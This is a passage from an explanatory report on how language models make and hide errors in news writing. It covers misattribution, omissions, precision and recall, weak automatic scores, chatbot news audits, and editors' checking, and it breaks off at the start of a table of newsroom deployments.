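A model can also attribute a statement to the wrong person. Setty describes a *Sacramento Bee* article about sexual assault allegations against a congressman. The newspaper's owner, McClatchy, has a tool that rewrites its reporters' stories for different audiences, and one sentence in the rewritten version mixed up the experiences of different women. The original reporters had reviewed that version and missed the mistake. McClatchy said an editor had found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses a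 statement came from. When witnesses are anonymous, there are no names to compare, so only someone who knows the original reporting well can catch such an error.

### A cited passage for every claim

Hagar and colleagues propose that newsrooms use tools that cite a passage for every claim, or require such citations when a tool doesn't supply them. They also want software to reject statements it can't trace to a source, and to keep each claim attached to its speaker through every step. In the senator's case, the one-page summary would include "Senator Hale, at the hearing: may be dangerous", and the second model could use that to write an accurate sentence.

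NotebookLM's lower error rate gives this idea some support. ChatGPT also searched the documents for relevant passages, so searching alone does not explain the difference. The citations may have helped, but the tools also differed in other ways, and NotebookLM still made both common errors.

Citations are most useful for catching outright inventions. An editor would have found no passage to support Poilievre's "turncoats" remark or ChatGPT's claim about retaliation against China. Citations also save editors time, since opening one passage is quicker than rereading a transcript. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a system that links every statement in a summary to its source passages, and presents it as an aid to human checking, not a replacement for it.

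A cited passage may not support the claim. *Where did you get that?* (2025) lists faults in summaries with source passages attached. One passage was about a different fire. In other cases, the summary was inconsistent with its passage because the time of an event had been changed, or the summary contained information that the passages lacked. The sentence "The app is dangerous" could likewise link to the senator's exact words. It would satisfy a rule that only requires a link, and an editor would catch the error only by opening the link and noticing the word "may".

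The result also depends on which document the story links to. If it cites the one-page summary instead of the transcript, the editor finds "is seen as dangerous", which seems close enough. A good citation has to lead to where somebody made the claim, though even then the editor can't tell from it whether the speaker was wrong.

Restricting a model to the supplied documents could also make stories thinner, because some of the best material in a report comes from elsewhere. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared summaries of research papers for a general audience written by five models with summaries written by people. When the checkers accepted outside evidence as well as the paper, the human summaries scored higher for factual accuracy. When they accepted only the paper, all five models scored higher, because the human writers had added correct background that the paper did not contain.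 A newsroom would do better to let the model add outside facts, each with its own citation.

Checking citations cannot reveal a missing claim, because the check covers only the sentences in the story. Suppose the next witness at the hearing was an engineer who had tested the app and found no danger. A story could quote Senator Hale exactly, keep her "may", link to the right line of the transcript and never mention the engineer, and every sentence would still pass the check.

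## Measuring what a report leaves out

To notice that the engineer is missing, an editor needs a list of what the story ought to contain. Researchers therefore use two measures. Precision is the share of a report's statements that are correct, and recall is the share of the important facts that it includes:

precision = correct statements ÷ all statements made

recall = important facts included ÷ all important facts

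Suppose a hearing produced 20 important facts, and a story about it makes ten statements, each correctly giving a different one of those facts. The story's precision is 10/10, or 100%, and its recall is 10/20, or 50%. If an editor deleted five of the statements, precision would stay at 100% but recall would fall to 25%. A system can therefore look perfectly accurate by writing very little. It could also reach full recall by printing the whole transcript, so a recall score means little unless the reports being compared are similar in length.

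Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For the story above it is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. A story with a precision of two-thirds and a recall of two-thirds also scores 0.67, but a third of its statements are false. Few editors would call those two stories equally good, so it is better to report precision and recall separately.

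### Who decides which facts matter

Recall measures completeness against a list of important facts, so the score depends on who writes the list. If a hospital closes its maternity unit at night, a rewrite of its press release could score 100% against the press office's list but do badly against one from the midwives' union or a pregnant reader.

A plain count also gives every fact on the list equal weight. Suppose five of the 20 facts from the hearing are central, including the engineer's test results. If an editor gives those five three points each and the other 15 one point each, the maximum score is 30.

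| | Central facts included | Minor facts included | Plain recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 5 of 5 | 5 of 15 | 50% | 67% |
| Story B | 0 of 5 | 10 of 15 | 50% | 33% |

Weights make the score more sensible, but they give people one more thing to disagree about. Even with weights, recall is not a test for material omissions. A report on London crime could include 19 of 20 listed facts, leave out only that February was shorter than January, and score 95% while misleading readers about the trend.

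### Summaries of council meetings

*I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) describes a test of recall on a routine newsroom job. Hilke Schellmann, an investigative reporter who teaches at New York University, ran the test with a team of academics and journalists. They gave four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity Pro) the transcripts and minutes of local government meetings in Clayton County, Georgia; Cleveland; and Long Beach, New York.

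Three of the six prompts asked for a summary of about 200 words, and three for one of about 500. In each group, one prompt was a bare request, one asked for plain language and key details, and one listed questions such as who spoke and what the council approved. Because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, the team ran every prompt five times. This produced 120 summaries of each meeting, which the team compared with human-written summaries.

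Every chatbot except Gemini wrote better short summaries than humans did, with more facts and almost no hallucinations. The simplest prompt, "Give me a short summary of this document," produced the most accurate results.

The long summaries were much worse than the short ones, with more hallucinations and only about half the facts in the human versions. Fewer than 1% of the facts from ChatGPT-4o, the most reliable of the four, were wrong or made up. Its long summaries therefore probably had nearly perfect precision and a recall of about a half, like the invented story about the hearing.

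The same tools did well on the 200-word summaries and badly on the 500-word ones, probably because 200 words have room only for the main decisions, which are easy to find, while a good 500-word summary also needs the smaller items scattered through a three-hour meeting. The people spent three to four hours on each long summary, and the chatbots took about a minute.

The chatbots' summaries were scored against human ones, which makes the result harder to interpret. A chatbot that reported a vote the human writer had skipped got no credit for it. Two reporters at the same meeting would also choose somewhat different facts, and a second set of human summaries would have shown how much of the gap came from such differences. Still, a gap of half is large, and Schellmann's advice follows from it. She recommends the tools for short summaries, with a human check, and advises against publishing the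 long ones. All four tools have since been superseded, so the exact share may well be out of date.

The team also tested whether AI research tools could find the background for a science story. It gave five tools, including Elicit, Consensus and Semantic Scholar, four award-winning papers and asked for related work. Each paper cited between 31 and 79 others. Most of the tools found fewer than 6% of these, although Semantic Scholar found about half in one case. A paper's citations are a debatable guide to which work matters, since authors also cite friends and rivals. But the tools' lists also barely overlapped, and many changed when the team repeated the test a few days later. CJR quotes the head of Consensus as replying that his company would not expect to outperform the scientists who wrote award-winning papers.

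### Disaster reports written from social media

The transcripts and minutes gave the chatbots a full record of each meeting. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, tested a case in which the input lacked most of the facts. After a disaster, aid organisations publish dated situation reports that set out what people need, what responders are doing and the main figures. Kumar compared 121 such reports with 261 that language models had written from Twitter posts. The disasters were Cyclone Idai in 2019, Hurricanes Irma and Maria and the Puebla earthquake in 2017, and the Kerala floods of 2018.

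Kumar decided what a report should contain by looking at what professionals put in theirs. A language model labelled the kinds of information in 56 reports on Cyclone Idai, software grouped similar labels, and Kumar merged the 25 most widespread groups into 15 topics, such as casualties, shelter, funding and access to the affected area. The method is reasonable, but the list is not neutral, because the United Nations humanitarian office wrote 44 of the 56 reports and more than half of the labels fell in groups that Kumar never reviewed. Logistics, for example, has no topic of its own.

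Another model then scored each report on each topic, giving 1 if the report covered it, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 if it didn't, and the report's overall score was the average. Two DeepSeek models wrote the machine reports, each with two prompts. With Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, the best combination of model and prompt scored 0.827 on Cyclone Idai and the professionals scored 0.821.

The machines' lead of 0.006 under the Gemini judge is far too small to mean anything. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.049 to 0.059, and the other three judges all put the professionals ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, gave the professionals 0.845 and the best machine group 0.819. The Gemini judge also received only the first 20,000 characters of each report, which cut off more than half of the professional ones on Idai. When Kumar had it judge 12 long reports in full, their scores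 rose by 0.056 on average, about nine times the machines' lead. The prompt behind the best machine score also listed the 15 topics the judge would look for and asked for them as headings.

The numbers in the reports lead to a very different conclusion. Kumar used a program to compare the numbers in each machine report with those in the official report and posts from the same day. The table shows the results for the three main events.

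| | Idai | Irma | Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures that the machine report gave | 11.0% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Official casualty figures that the machine report gave | 33.0% | 52.1% | 12.5% |
| Machine figures that the official report also gave | 14.9% | 16.3% | 15.3% |
| Machine figures found in the day's posts | 85.4% | 90.1% | 85.8% |
| Official figures found in the day's posts | 14.3% | 14.3% | 19.6% |

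The top row shows recall for figures. A machine report on Hurricane Irma could have a section on almost every expected topic and still omit about 19 in 20 of the official numbers. The third row shows what Kumar calls precision, but this measure is stricter than the definition above because it counts any figure absent from the official report as a miss, even though such a figure is only unverified and may be true.

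The last two rows explain most of the problem. The models were largely faithful to the posts and took most of their figures from them, but the posts rarely contained the official figures. Most of the matches in the bottom row are coincidences, such as a 12 that refers to villages in one place and hours in another. Kumar checked 25 of these matches by hand and found only four in which the two numbers meant the same thing. In a check of 50 official figures that the program had marked as absent, five did appear in the posts in some form. Applying both error rates to the whole set suggests that the posts contained about 11% of the official figures, although the small samples make this a rough estimate.

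A better model could not have recovered the missing information from the same posts. They were a sample of about 77,000 out of some 24 million, so the full stream may have held more, but it is unlikely to have held everything. In every comparison, the machine reports did worse than the professional ones at giving details such as the issuing organisation, the report number and the date of the information. These details belong to the official document, and people posting on social media have no reason to include them. Kumar suggests connecting such a system to the channels that supply official figures and using social media to spot places that need checking.

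Recall depends on whether the list contains the important facts in the source material or the important facts about the event. A summary of the posts could include nearly every important fact in them and still miss most of the important facts about the event. Developers can check whether the software works by measuring recall against the source material, but readers need it measured against the event.

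### Why common automatic scores miss omissions

Listing facts and checking reports against them by hand takes a long time, so researchers often use scores that a program can calculate. Kumar tested three of these scores on the disaster reports.

ROUGE-L measures how many words a text shares with a reference text in the same order. Suppose the reference is "The flood killed 120 people and cut off three villages", and a machine writes "The flood killed 12 people and cut off three villages". Nine of the ten words match, so the score is 0.90, although the death toll is wrong by a factor of ten. The sentence "Three villages are isolated and 120 people have died in the flooding" is correct, but only two of its words match the reference in order, so it scores 0.18.

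BERTScore is meant to avoid this by comparing meanings. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its use in the sentence, and the program matches the words whose numbers are most alike. In the third method, a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, rates a report from 1 to 10 for usefulness, clarity, organisation and credibility.

ROUGE-L, BERTScore and the general rating did not reliably track how many of the 15 topics a report covered. ROUGE-L had no clear relationship with coverage in any of the main events. BERTScore tended to be lower for more complete reports, with correlations between −0.43 and −0.47, partly because complete reports are longer and BERTScore was lower for long reports. The general rating rose slightly with coverage for Cyclone Idai and fell for the two hurricanes, but none of these relationships was statistically reliable.

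A research competition for systems that write situation reports ranks its entrants by the average of BERTScore and a similar measure, BLEURT. Kumar did not test BLEURT, but because BERTScore makes up half of the average, the competition could easily rank a system higher even though its reports leave out more.

The missing figures also show a weakness in the topic score, since a model can get full marks for covering "casualties" in two vague sentences. Kumar alone checked the judges, and agreed with Gemini on 91 of 100 items. But Kumar had also approved the list of topics, so an aid worker might have agreed less often. The comparison of figures is the strongest part of the study because it needs no AI judge, but even there, the hand check showed that most of the apparent matches between official figures and posts were false.

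### Chatbots answering questions about the news

The largest study in which journalists judged missing context is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 common questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and opinions wrongly added to a broadcaster's work.

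They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by problems with accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Gemini raised the overall figure a lot. It had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three chatbots.

The study tested chatbot answers to questions such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", not news articles, and no editor saw the answers first. Its 45% rate of serious faults therefore can't be applied to machine-written news. No one rated human-written answers in the same way, so the 45% can't be compared with a human score either. The tasks are still related, because a chatbot answering a news question has to find reports, choose facts from them and write a short account, much as a newsroom tool does.

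BBC/EBU define context as the facts and opinions needed for a non-expert to understand the answer fully and for the answer to be fair. This is closer to a test for material omissions than to a measure of recall, because the journalists had no list of required facts. One ChatGPT answer said that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. According to the source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the events, so climate change had intensified 86% of those studied. Dividing by 219 instead gives 11%, which makes climate change look like a minor influence. As with the London crime totals, the answer needed a different denominator.

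When asked about the recovery of the sunken superyacht *Bayesian*, Copilot left out the death of a diver, which had delayed the work for weeks. It also gave only one side of a radio debate about China's exports. Copilot had significant problems with context in 23% of its answers, compared with about 10% for each of the other assistants. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot's answers were the shortest.

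The share of answers judged to have a significant context problem ranged from 4% at one broadcaster to 24% at another. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between languages, but each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, and some were probably stricter than others. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because chatbots use their work and compete for their audience. But their examples are good enough that it is hard to dismiss the findings because of that interest.

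The BBC had run a similar test alone in December 2024, and its own results from the two rounds give some idea of the trend.

| BBC answers with a significant issue | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

The first round had 362 answers and the second had 237, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 51% to 37%. The method changed slightly between rounds. The BBC also used paid versions of some chatbots in the first round but only free versions in the second, which if anything would make the improvement look smaller. Most of the improvement in context came from Gemini, whose rate of context problems fell from 36% to 5%, while Copilot's stayed at about 24%.

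### Audits from 2026

Chatbots have become much better at finding a specific fact in the news. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC reports over two weeks in February 2026, usually within a day of a report's publication. The best four answered more than 90% correctly, with Gemini 3 Flash highest at 95.6%. In a smaller test without answer options, the best systems did 11% to 13% worse.

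These scores are a poor measure of omission because each question specified the fact to find, such as the city hosting a round of peace talks. A reporter covering the talks has to decide, without being given a question, that the city matters. When Suzgun and colleagues added a subtle false detail to the questions, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%. Over 70% of the ordinary errors arose because the chatbot had found the wrong source or no useful one. When it had the right source, it usually gave the right answer. Weak search therefore limits a chatbot much as the social media posts limited the disaster reports.

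Accuracy looks worse in an audit by the company Forum AI. Its *Introducing NewsBench*, published in May 2026, reports that about 30% of 12,542 answers from four chatbots contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Across all four, the rate was nearly 36% for questions about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

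This does not contradict the high scores on single facts, because small error rates add up over a full answer. With 20 independent statements per answer, an error rate of 1.8% per statement would be enough to explain the 30%. The differences between chatbots may be less exact than they look. Forum AI describes the answers as "expert-judged", but the experts set the standards and AI judges did the marking. The AI judges agreed with the experts 86% of the time, which is too low to measure a 9% error rate very precisely.

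Forum AI also reports that about 90% of answers on the US midterm elections had at least one of three flaws: a factual error, a lean towards one party or a citation of a foreign state-controlled outlet. Like the broadcasters' 45%, this figure combines very different faults, and an editor would learn more from the separate rates.

A clear case of correct facts with bad framing comes from Norway. The fact-checking company Factiverse and Revontulet, a firm that tracks extremism, put 208 prompts about the terrorist attacks of 22 July 2011 to nine chatbots. *Norway’s deadliest terrorist attack, through the eyes of AI chatbots* (Vatndal, Setty and Jacob, 2026) reports that the chatbots generally stated the basic facts correctly and rejected conspiracy theories. Several then weakened that rejection by saying there were "legitimate concerns" behind the same theories. In reply to one leading question,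 Meta's Llama said it was "essential to consider the context and implications of such a claim". Claude Sonnet 5 answered no to the same prompt and pointed out that the attacker had killed 77 people, most of them teenagers.

An answer could contain only true statements, include every fact on the list and still suggest that a mass murderer had a point, and neither precision nor recall would catch this fault. Several chatbots also accepted or failed to correct a false claim that the attacker had no ties to a political party. The chatbots' scores ranged from 64% to 96%, but the two AI graders that marked the answers differed by as much as 17 points, so positions in the middle of the ranking could depend on the grader. Vatndal and colleagues also work for a company that sells checking tools.

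The idea that chatbots now get facts right but fail on context comes partly from reports that group this audit with others. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) places it beside work by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. But NewsGuard measures how often chatbots repeat provably false claims, which is a failure of accuracy. NewsGuard (2025) reports a rate of 18% in August 2024 and 35% a year later, and Jordaan gives the latest quarterly figure as more than 28%. NewsGuard builds its prompts around false claims, so ordinary questions should produce fewer such errors.

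Chatbots look better when they are compared with search engines. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Most of the other audits compare chatbots with a perfect answer, but a reader who gives up a chatbot may turn to a search engine instead.

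The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has come closest to testing for specific missing facts. Its staff asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity's first report on the project, reports that many of the answers were reliable and that none repeated the main false claims about its more sensitive topics. The recurring faults included outdated rules and missing caveats about the four nations of the United Kingdom. Several chatbots presented a rule from one nation as if it applied in all four.

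Such a caveat may be as short as "in England". Working-age adults usually pay a prescription charge in England, but not in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. If an answer leaves out "in England", one checker might mark the statement as false and another might mark the caveat as missing, so the same fault could lower precision in one study and recall in another. Full Fact publishes its model answers with the questions, so anyone who disagrees with a mark can see which facts and caveats Full Fact expected.

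## Why readers and editors overlook these faults

An answer about prescription charges reads as smoothly without the words "in England" as with them. Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in information "fluency", and a common worry about machine-written news is that readers treat fluent prose as a sign of sound reporting. This would be a serious problem only if people believed easy text more readily and machines wrote easy text, and the evidence only partly supports each claim.

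Readers could reasonably treat good writing as a rough sign of good reporting, because a newspaper that could afford clean, well-ordered prose could usually also afford reporters and sub-editors. Language models weaken that connection because they write equally clean prose whether they are given a full transcript or only part of a press release.

### Ease of reading and judged truth

In a well-known experiment, the psychologists Reber and Schwarz varied how easily people could read a set of statements by changing only the colour of the letters. Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025), in *Processing of veracity cues*, report that people judged black statements on a white background to be true more often than chance. For yellow statements on white, their judgments were at chance level. Whether a statement was actually true made no difference. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. (A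 standard deviation measures how widely ratings usually vary, which lets researchers compare studies that use different scales.)

Even this small effect may not be reliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online experiments of the same kind for *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*. People read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them any truer.

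Repeating a statement also makes it easier to take in, and far more research exists on repetition. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than one of a new statement about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. For headlines the effect was only 0.17, or about 55%. In studies that asked people to judge a statement's truth when they first read it, the effect was 0.10, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

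These results suggest that an error becomes somewhat more believable when many outlets copy it. They are weaker evidence about prose style, because repetition may also work by strengthening the links between ideas in memory.

Ye and colleagues also found no clear protection from a general warning that some statements might be false, which is discouraging for newspapers that rely on a line saying AI can make mistakes. Cues attached to particular statements helped much more. When a statement first appeared with a phrase such as "it is unlikely that", or came from a source people knew to be unreliable, repetition made it seem less true. Only 23 of the 366 results in the review concern these two kinds of cue, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a model that drops "may" or a speaker's name removes a cue of roughly this kind.

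The research closest to news prose concerns science writing. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an experiment in which non-experts read arguments about medical issues, written either with many technical terms or with those terms translated into familiar words. Readers of the easier version agreed more with the claims, felt more confident in their own judgment and had less desire to consult an expert. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* reports that several later studies also found that people rated more comprehensible texts as more credible.

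An easy argument may persuade people because they can follow it, which would be a good reason to agree. The reduced desire to ask an expert is more worrying, since a reader who feels no need to look further will not discover what a report left out. Still, none of these experiments compared a smooth news report with a clumsy one missing the same fact, so it remains an inference that fluency makes readers overlook such omissions.

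### Readers and template text

Template systems often produce text that is harder to read than a journalist's. In a 2024 study, 3,135 British readers each saw one of 24 published articles. The articles formed 12 pairs, according to City St George's, the London university where the project's leader works. Both articles in a pair used the same data and angle and covered the same area, but journalists wrote one entirely by hand, while the other began as a template-based report from the agency RADAR.

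Readers found the automated articles significantly harder to understand. They were less satisfied with the number of figures, the use of rounding and percentages, and some of the words. They also thought the descriptions did less to help them picture the story. But they rated the structure and flow of the two kinds of article about the same.

Journalists had sub-edited those automated articles before publication. A related paper, *Audience reception of news articles made with various levels of automation* (Stalph, Thurman and Thäsler-Kordonouri, 2023), indicates how much the editing helped. It reports results from 4,734 readers, some of whom saw RADAR's original text. The table gives the average ratings. Liking was rated from −30 to +30, and the other two rows appear to use the same scale.

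| | Written by hand | Automated | Automated, then edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 16.2 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Numbers easy to understand | 14.7 | 10.2 | 10.9 |
| Liking | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

Editing made no significant difference to either measure of understanding. The editors had, for example, added quotations from local spokespeople or cut material irrelevant to their readers, which does little for a paragraph with too many percentages. AlphaGalileo's *AI-generated news is harder to understand* quotes Sina Thäsler-Kordonouri, first author of the 2024 study, as saying that newsrooms need to refine human involvement as well as maintain it.

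The two papers almost certainly describe the same survey, so they should not count as independent evidence. The groups that read handwritten and edited articles had 1,758 and 1,377 members, which add up to exactly 3,135. The edited articles scored a modest 2.9 points below the handwritten ones, or about 0.23 standard deviations, and article type explained only 1.3% of the variation in how easy readers found the text. Readers judged their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they noticed anything missing.

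Graefe and Bohlken's *Automated Journalism* (2020) combined 12 earlier experiments with a total of 4,473 participants. Readers found human-written news much more readable, but when the texts named no author, they rated the two kinds as equally credible. If readability strongly affected belief, the automated texts should have seemed less credible. The comparison is not exact, because only five of the 12 experiments measured readability, but it counts against a large effect.

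Graefe and Bohlken put the readability gap at 2.8 standard deviations, which is hard to believe, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size. The gap is more than ten times the one in the British survey. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of one point, it would cover 2.8 of the four points between the lowest and highest ratings.

The byline affected credibility more than the text did. Readers rated the author of the same article as more credible when they believed a journalist had written it. In *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, Wang and Huang reviewed 30 experiments and also found that machine authorship slightly lowered credibility. Readers who know that software wrote a report may therefore be a little more sceptical, but most newspapers that use AI do not tell them.

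### Readers and language models

Most of those experiments used text generated from templates, and the readability gap seems to disappear when language models write the articles. *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality* (2024) reports an experiment in which 599 Swiss readers rated articles by journalists, AI-assisted articles and fully AI-generated articles as similar in credibility, readability and expertise.

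In some tests, people find machine-written text more readable than human writing. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a model, and found the human one more readable only about 30% of the time. They also tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one, though this tendency was weaker among those who received feedback on their guesses. Critics of automated journalism worry about a similar shortcut, in which readers judge whether a text is true by how smoothly it reads, but here participants used smoothness to judge who had written it.

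In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked people with expertise in machine learning to rate abstracts of research papers. These readers preferred abstracts that a model had edited to those written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. They struggled to tell the three kinds apart, but their guesses about AI involvement still affected their ratings.

Models do not always write more readable text. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) used automatic measures of style and found that the models' explanations were more complex than the human ones. They also expressed less certainty and offered less evidence. The result probably depends on the model, the subject and the instructions, and a newsroom can ask for shorter sentences.

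Readers could make up for some faults by trusting machine-written text less, but only if they recognised it. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on news by human writers and six language models. Participants could not reliably tell human writing from machine writing, even when the text came from a small model. People who said they knew the field did somewhat better.

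Many people also trust AI summaries when they know AI wrote them. BBC/EBU cite a separate 2025 BBC survey in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. In the same survey, 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

Other surveys suggest more caution than the word "completely" implies. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025), which covers six countries including Britain, describes trust in AI search answers as moderate and conditional. The two findings can both be true if a minority is confident and the majority is hesitant. Chatbots give people little reason to hesitate. A refusal would at least signal that a question is difficult, but the four assistants in the broadcasters' tests refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

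### What an editor can see on the page

An editor has an advantage over readers because the editor can usually consult the source material, but how much this helps depends on the fault. For example, a model's 400-word story about the three-hour hearing on the phone app might call Senator Hale "Senator Hall", drop the "may" from her claim that the app may be dangerous, and leave out the engineer who found no danger.

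Because the wrong name, "Hall", appears in the article, the editor can search the transcript for it, find nothing and correct the mistake within seconds, without understanding the dispute.

The claim about danger is also on the page, but the editor must first suspect it, and has little reason to suspect a fluent sentence that contains no odd name or number.

An editor who was not at the hearing would have to read the whole transcript to discover that the story left out the engineer. At 150 spoken words a minute, the transcript would run to 27,000 words and take nearly two hours to read at 250 words a minute. A reporter who sat through the hearing would probably notice the omission by the end of the story.

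The same factual check can take seconds or hours, depending on who does it. When a newsroom uses a model to replace the reporting as well as the writing, it loses the person who could have checked the story quickly.

### Checking in Norwegian newsrooms

Trattner (2026) makes this argument in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, using estimates from working newspapers. He directs a media research centre at the University of Bergen that receives some of its funding from two of the organisations he describes, the media group Schibsted and its regional daily Bergens Tidende.

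Norway's largest newspaper, VG, publishes about 200 new articles a day. For each one, a model suggests a headline, search terms and other details. A second model checks the suggestions, then a journalist does, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. In October 2026, across all the newsrooms with this system, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts. The actual error rate may be higher or lower, since some rejections may have been false alarms and some faults may have passed.

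At Bergens Tidende, reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. The paper does not currently let AI write them, but a model produces a short version of each finished story. The paper's development editor estimated that a reporter takes a few seconds to a couple of minutes to check this version, and that an editor's check adds a minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes the reporter three to five minutes.

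On these estimates, the reporter saves one to five minutes a story, or 15 to 100 minutes a day for the whole paper. The saving is useful but modest, and it is less certain than it looks because none of the organisations had timed the work.

The development editor guessed that one in ten short versions needed a fix, usually because the grammar was clumsy or the version missed what the reporter considered the most important point. The reporter can spot such an omission because they already know the story. Hallucinations almost never occurred, he said, and the paper knew of no critical mistake it had published this way.

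Trattner contrasts this with office work. In a survey of 3,200 employees by the software company Workday, people spent nearly 40% of the time they saved with AI on redoing its work. In another survey, of 1,150 American employees, people spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but was not. Those documents were longer than a news summary, so the comparison is loose. But Trattner points out that the person checking them had often not done the original work, and first had to find out what a correct answer would look like.

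A member of Schibsted's AI team told him that hallucinations were "surprisingly common", but she was speaking of AI-generated content in general. The account from Bergens Tidende, which seems to contradict hers, was only about summarising finished articles. That task may produce fewer errors, and a checker who knows the article may find them faster. Trattner says he cannot separate the two explanations.

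Broader use at a small paper caused more problems. Fjell-Ljom, in Røros, began testing models in January 2026 and has since used them on hundreds of stories, including to summarise documents, rewrite press releases and draft articles. *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (Vold, 2026), an opinion article by two of the paper's editors, reports that the models invented quotations, confused dates and sums, lost important context and sounded more certain than the sources allowed.

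When the editors asked for a summary of a meeting's minutes, the model several times included quotations, although the minutes had none. The content of the quotations was not exactly wrong, but nobody had said the words. Adding a step in which the model checked its own quotations reduced the problem. Vold does not report a similar remedy for lost context.

According to Vold, the errors arose when the task was unclear, the model had too little context, or nobody had decided where a person must check the work. Fjell-Ljom now leaves the final decision to a person whenever a task calls for journalistic judgment or an error would be serious. Where fixed rules can do a job, the paper prefers them to a language model.

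### How many faults reviewers catch

The Norwegian accounts describe faults that people noticed. The figure of one summary in ten needing a fix leaves out any missing facts that editors overlooked, and the newspaper learns of those only if a reader complains. To judge how well human review works, a newsroom would need to know what share of all faults its reviewers catch, and there seems to be no published figure for editors checking AI-written news.

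The closest evidence concerns errors visible in the text. The annotators who checked human-written basketball reports for Thomson and colleagues caught 94% of the false details planted in them, but they worked in threes, had the statistics available and had no other job to do. Even reporters who know the story can miss errors. The *Sacramento Bee* reporters reviewed the rewritten version of their own article and didn't notice that it had mixed up different women's experiences.

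Tiredness may lower the rate further. Loth and colleagues found that people became worse at judging texts after about 30 in a row, but their participants averaged only 2.2 judgments each. With 2,318 judgments in total, at most 77 people can have reached 30, so the threshold is a rough guess. Participants were also guessing who wrote a text and whether it was genuine, which is a different task from comparing a story with its sources. Still, an editor who spends all afternoon approving summaries, nine in ten of which are sound, could plausibly lose concentration too.

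Adding a second reviewer helps much more with some faults than with others. As a hypothetical example, suppose a day's output contains ten wrong names and ten missing facts, and each reviewer independently catches 90% of the wrong names but only 20% of the missing facts.

| | Wrong names left | Missing facts left |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 10 |
| One reviewer | 1 | 8 |
| Two reviewers | 0.1 | 6.4 |

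The second reviewer catches nearly all the remaining wrong names but misses most of the omissions. The estimate of 6.4 remaining omissions is optimistic if both reviewers see only the finished story, because they will tend to overlook the same things. As many as eight could then remain. A second check by someone who attended the event would help more than one by another person at the same desk.

In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, repetition had little effect on people who had judged each statement's truth when they first read it. An editor who explicitly judges whether each sentence is true might likewise be less swayed by smooth prose than one who reads for style first. Nobody appears to have tested this on editors.

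A newsroom could test its reviewers by planting faults in drafts, such as wrong names, missing facts and missing attributions, and counting how many the reviewers find before publication. Fjell-Ljom's editors admit that they have not yet built systematic tests even for their models. They plan to assemble fixed sets of journalistic tasks to rerun whenever a model, a prompt or a working method changes.

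## What newsroom deployments have shown

Few newsrooms have published an error rate for their automated stories, and outsiders have rarely been able to check those rates. Most of the evidence comes from publishers' statements and corrections, and from reporting by other journalists. The table lists the better-documented deployments.

| Deployment | Written from | Checked by | Output | Main fault |
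|---|---|---|---|---|
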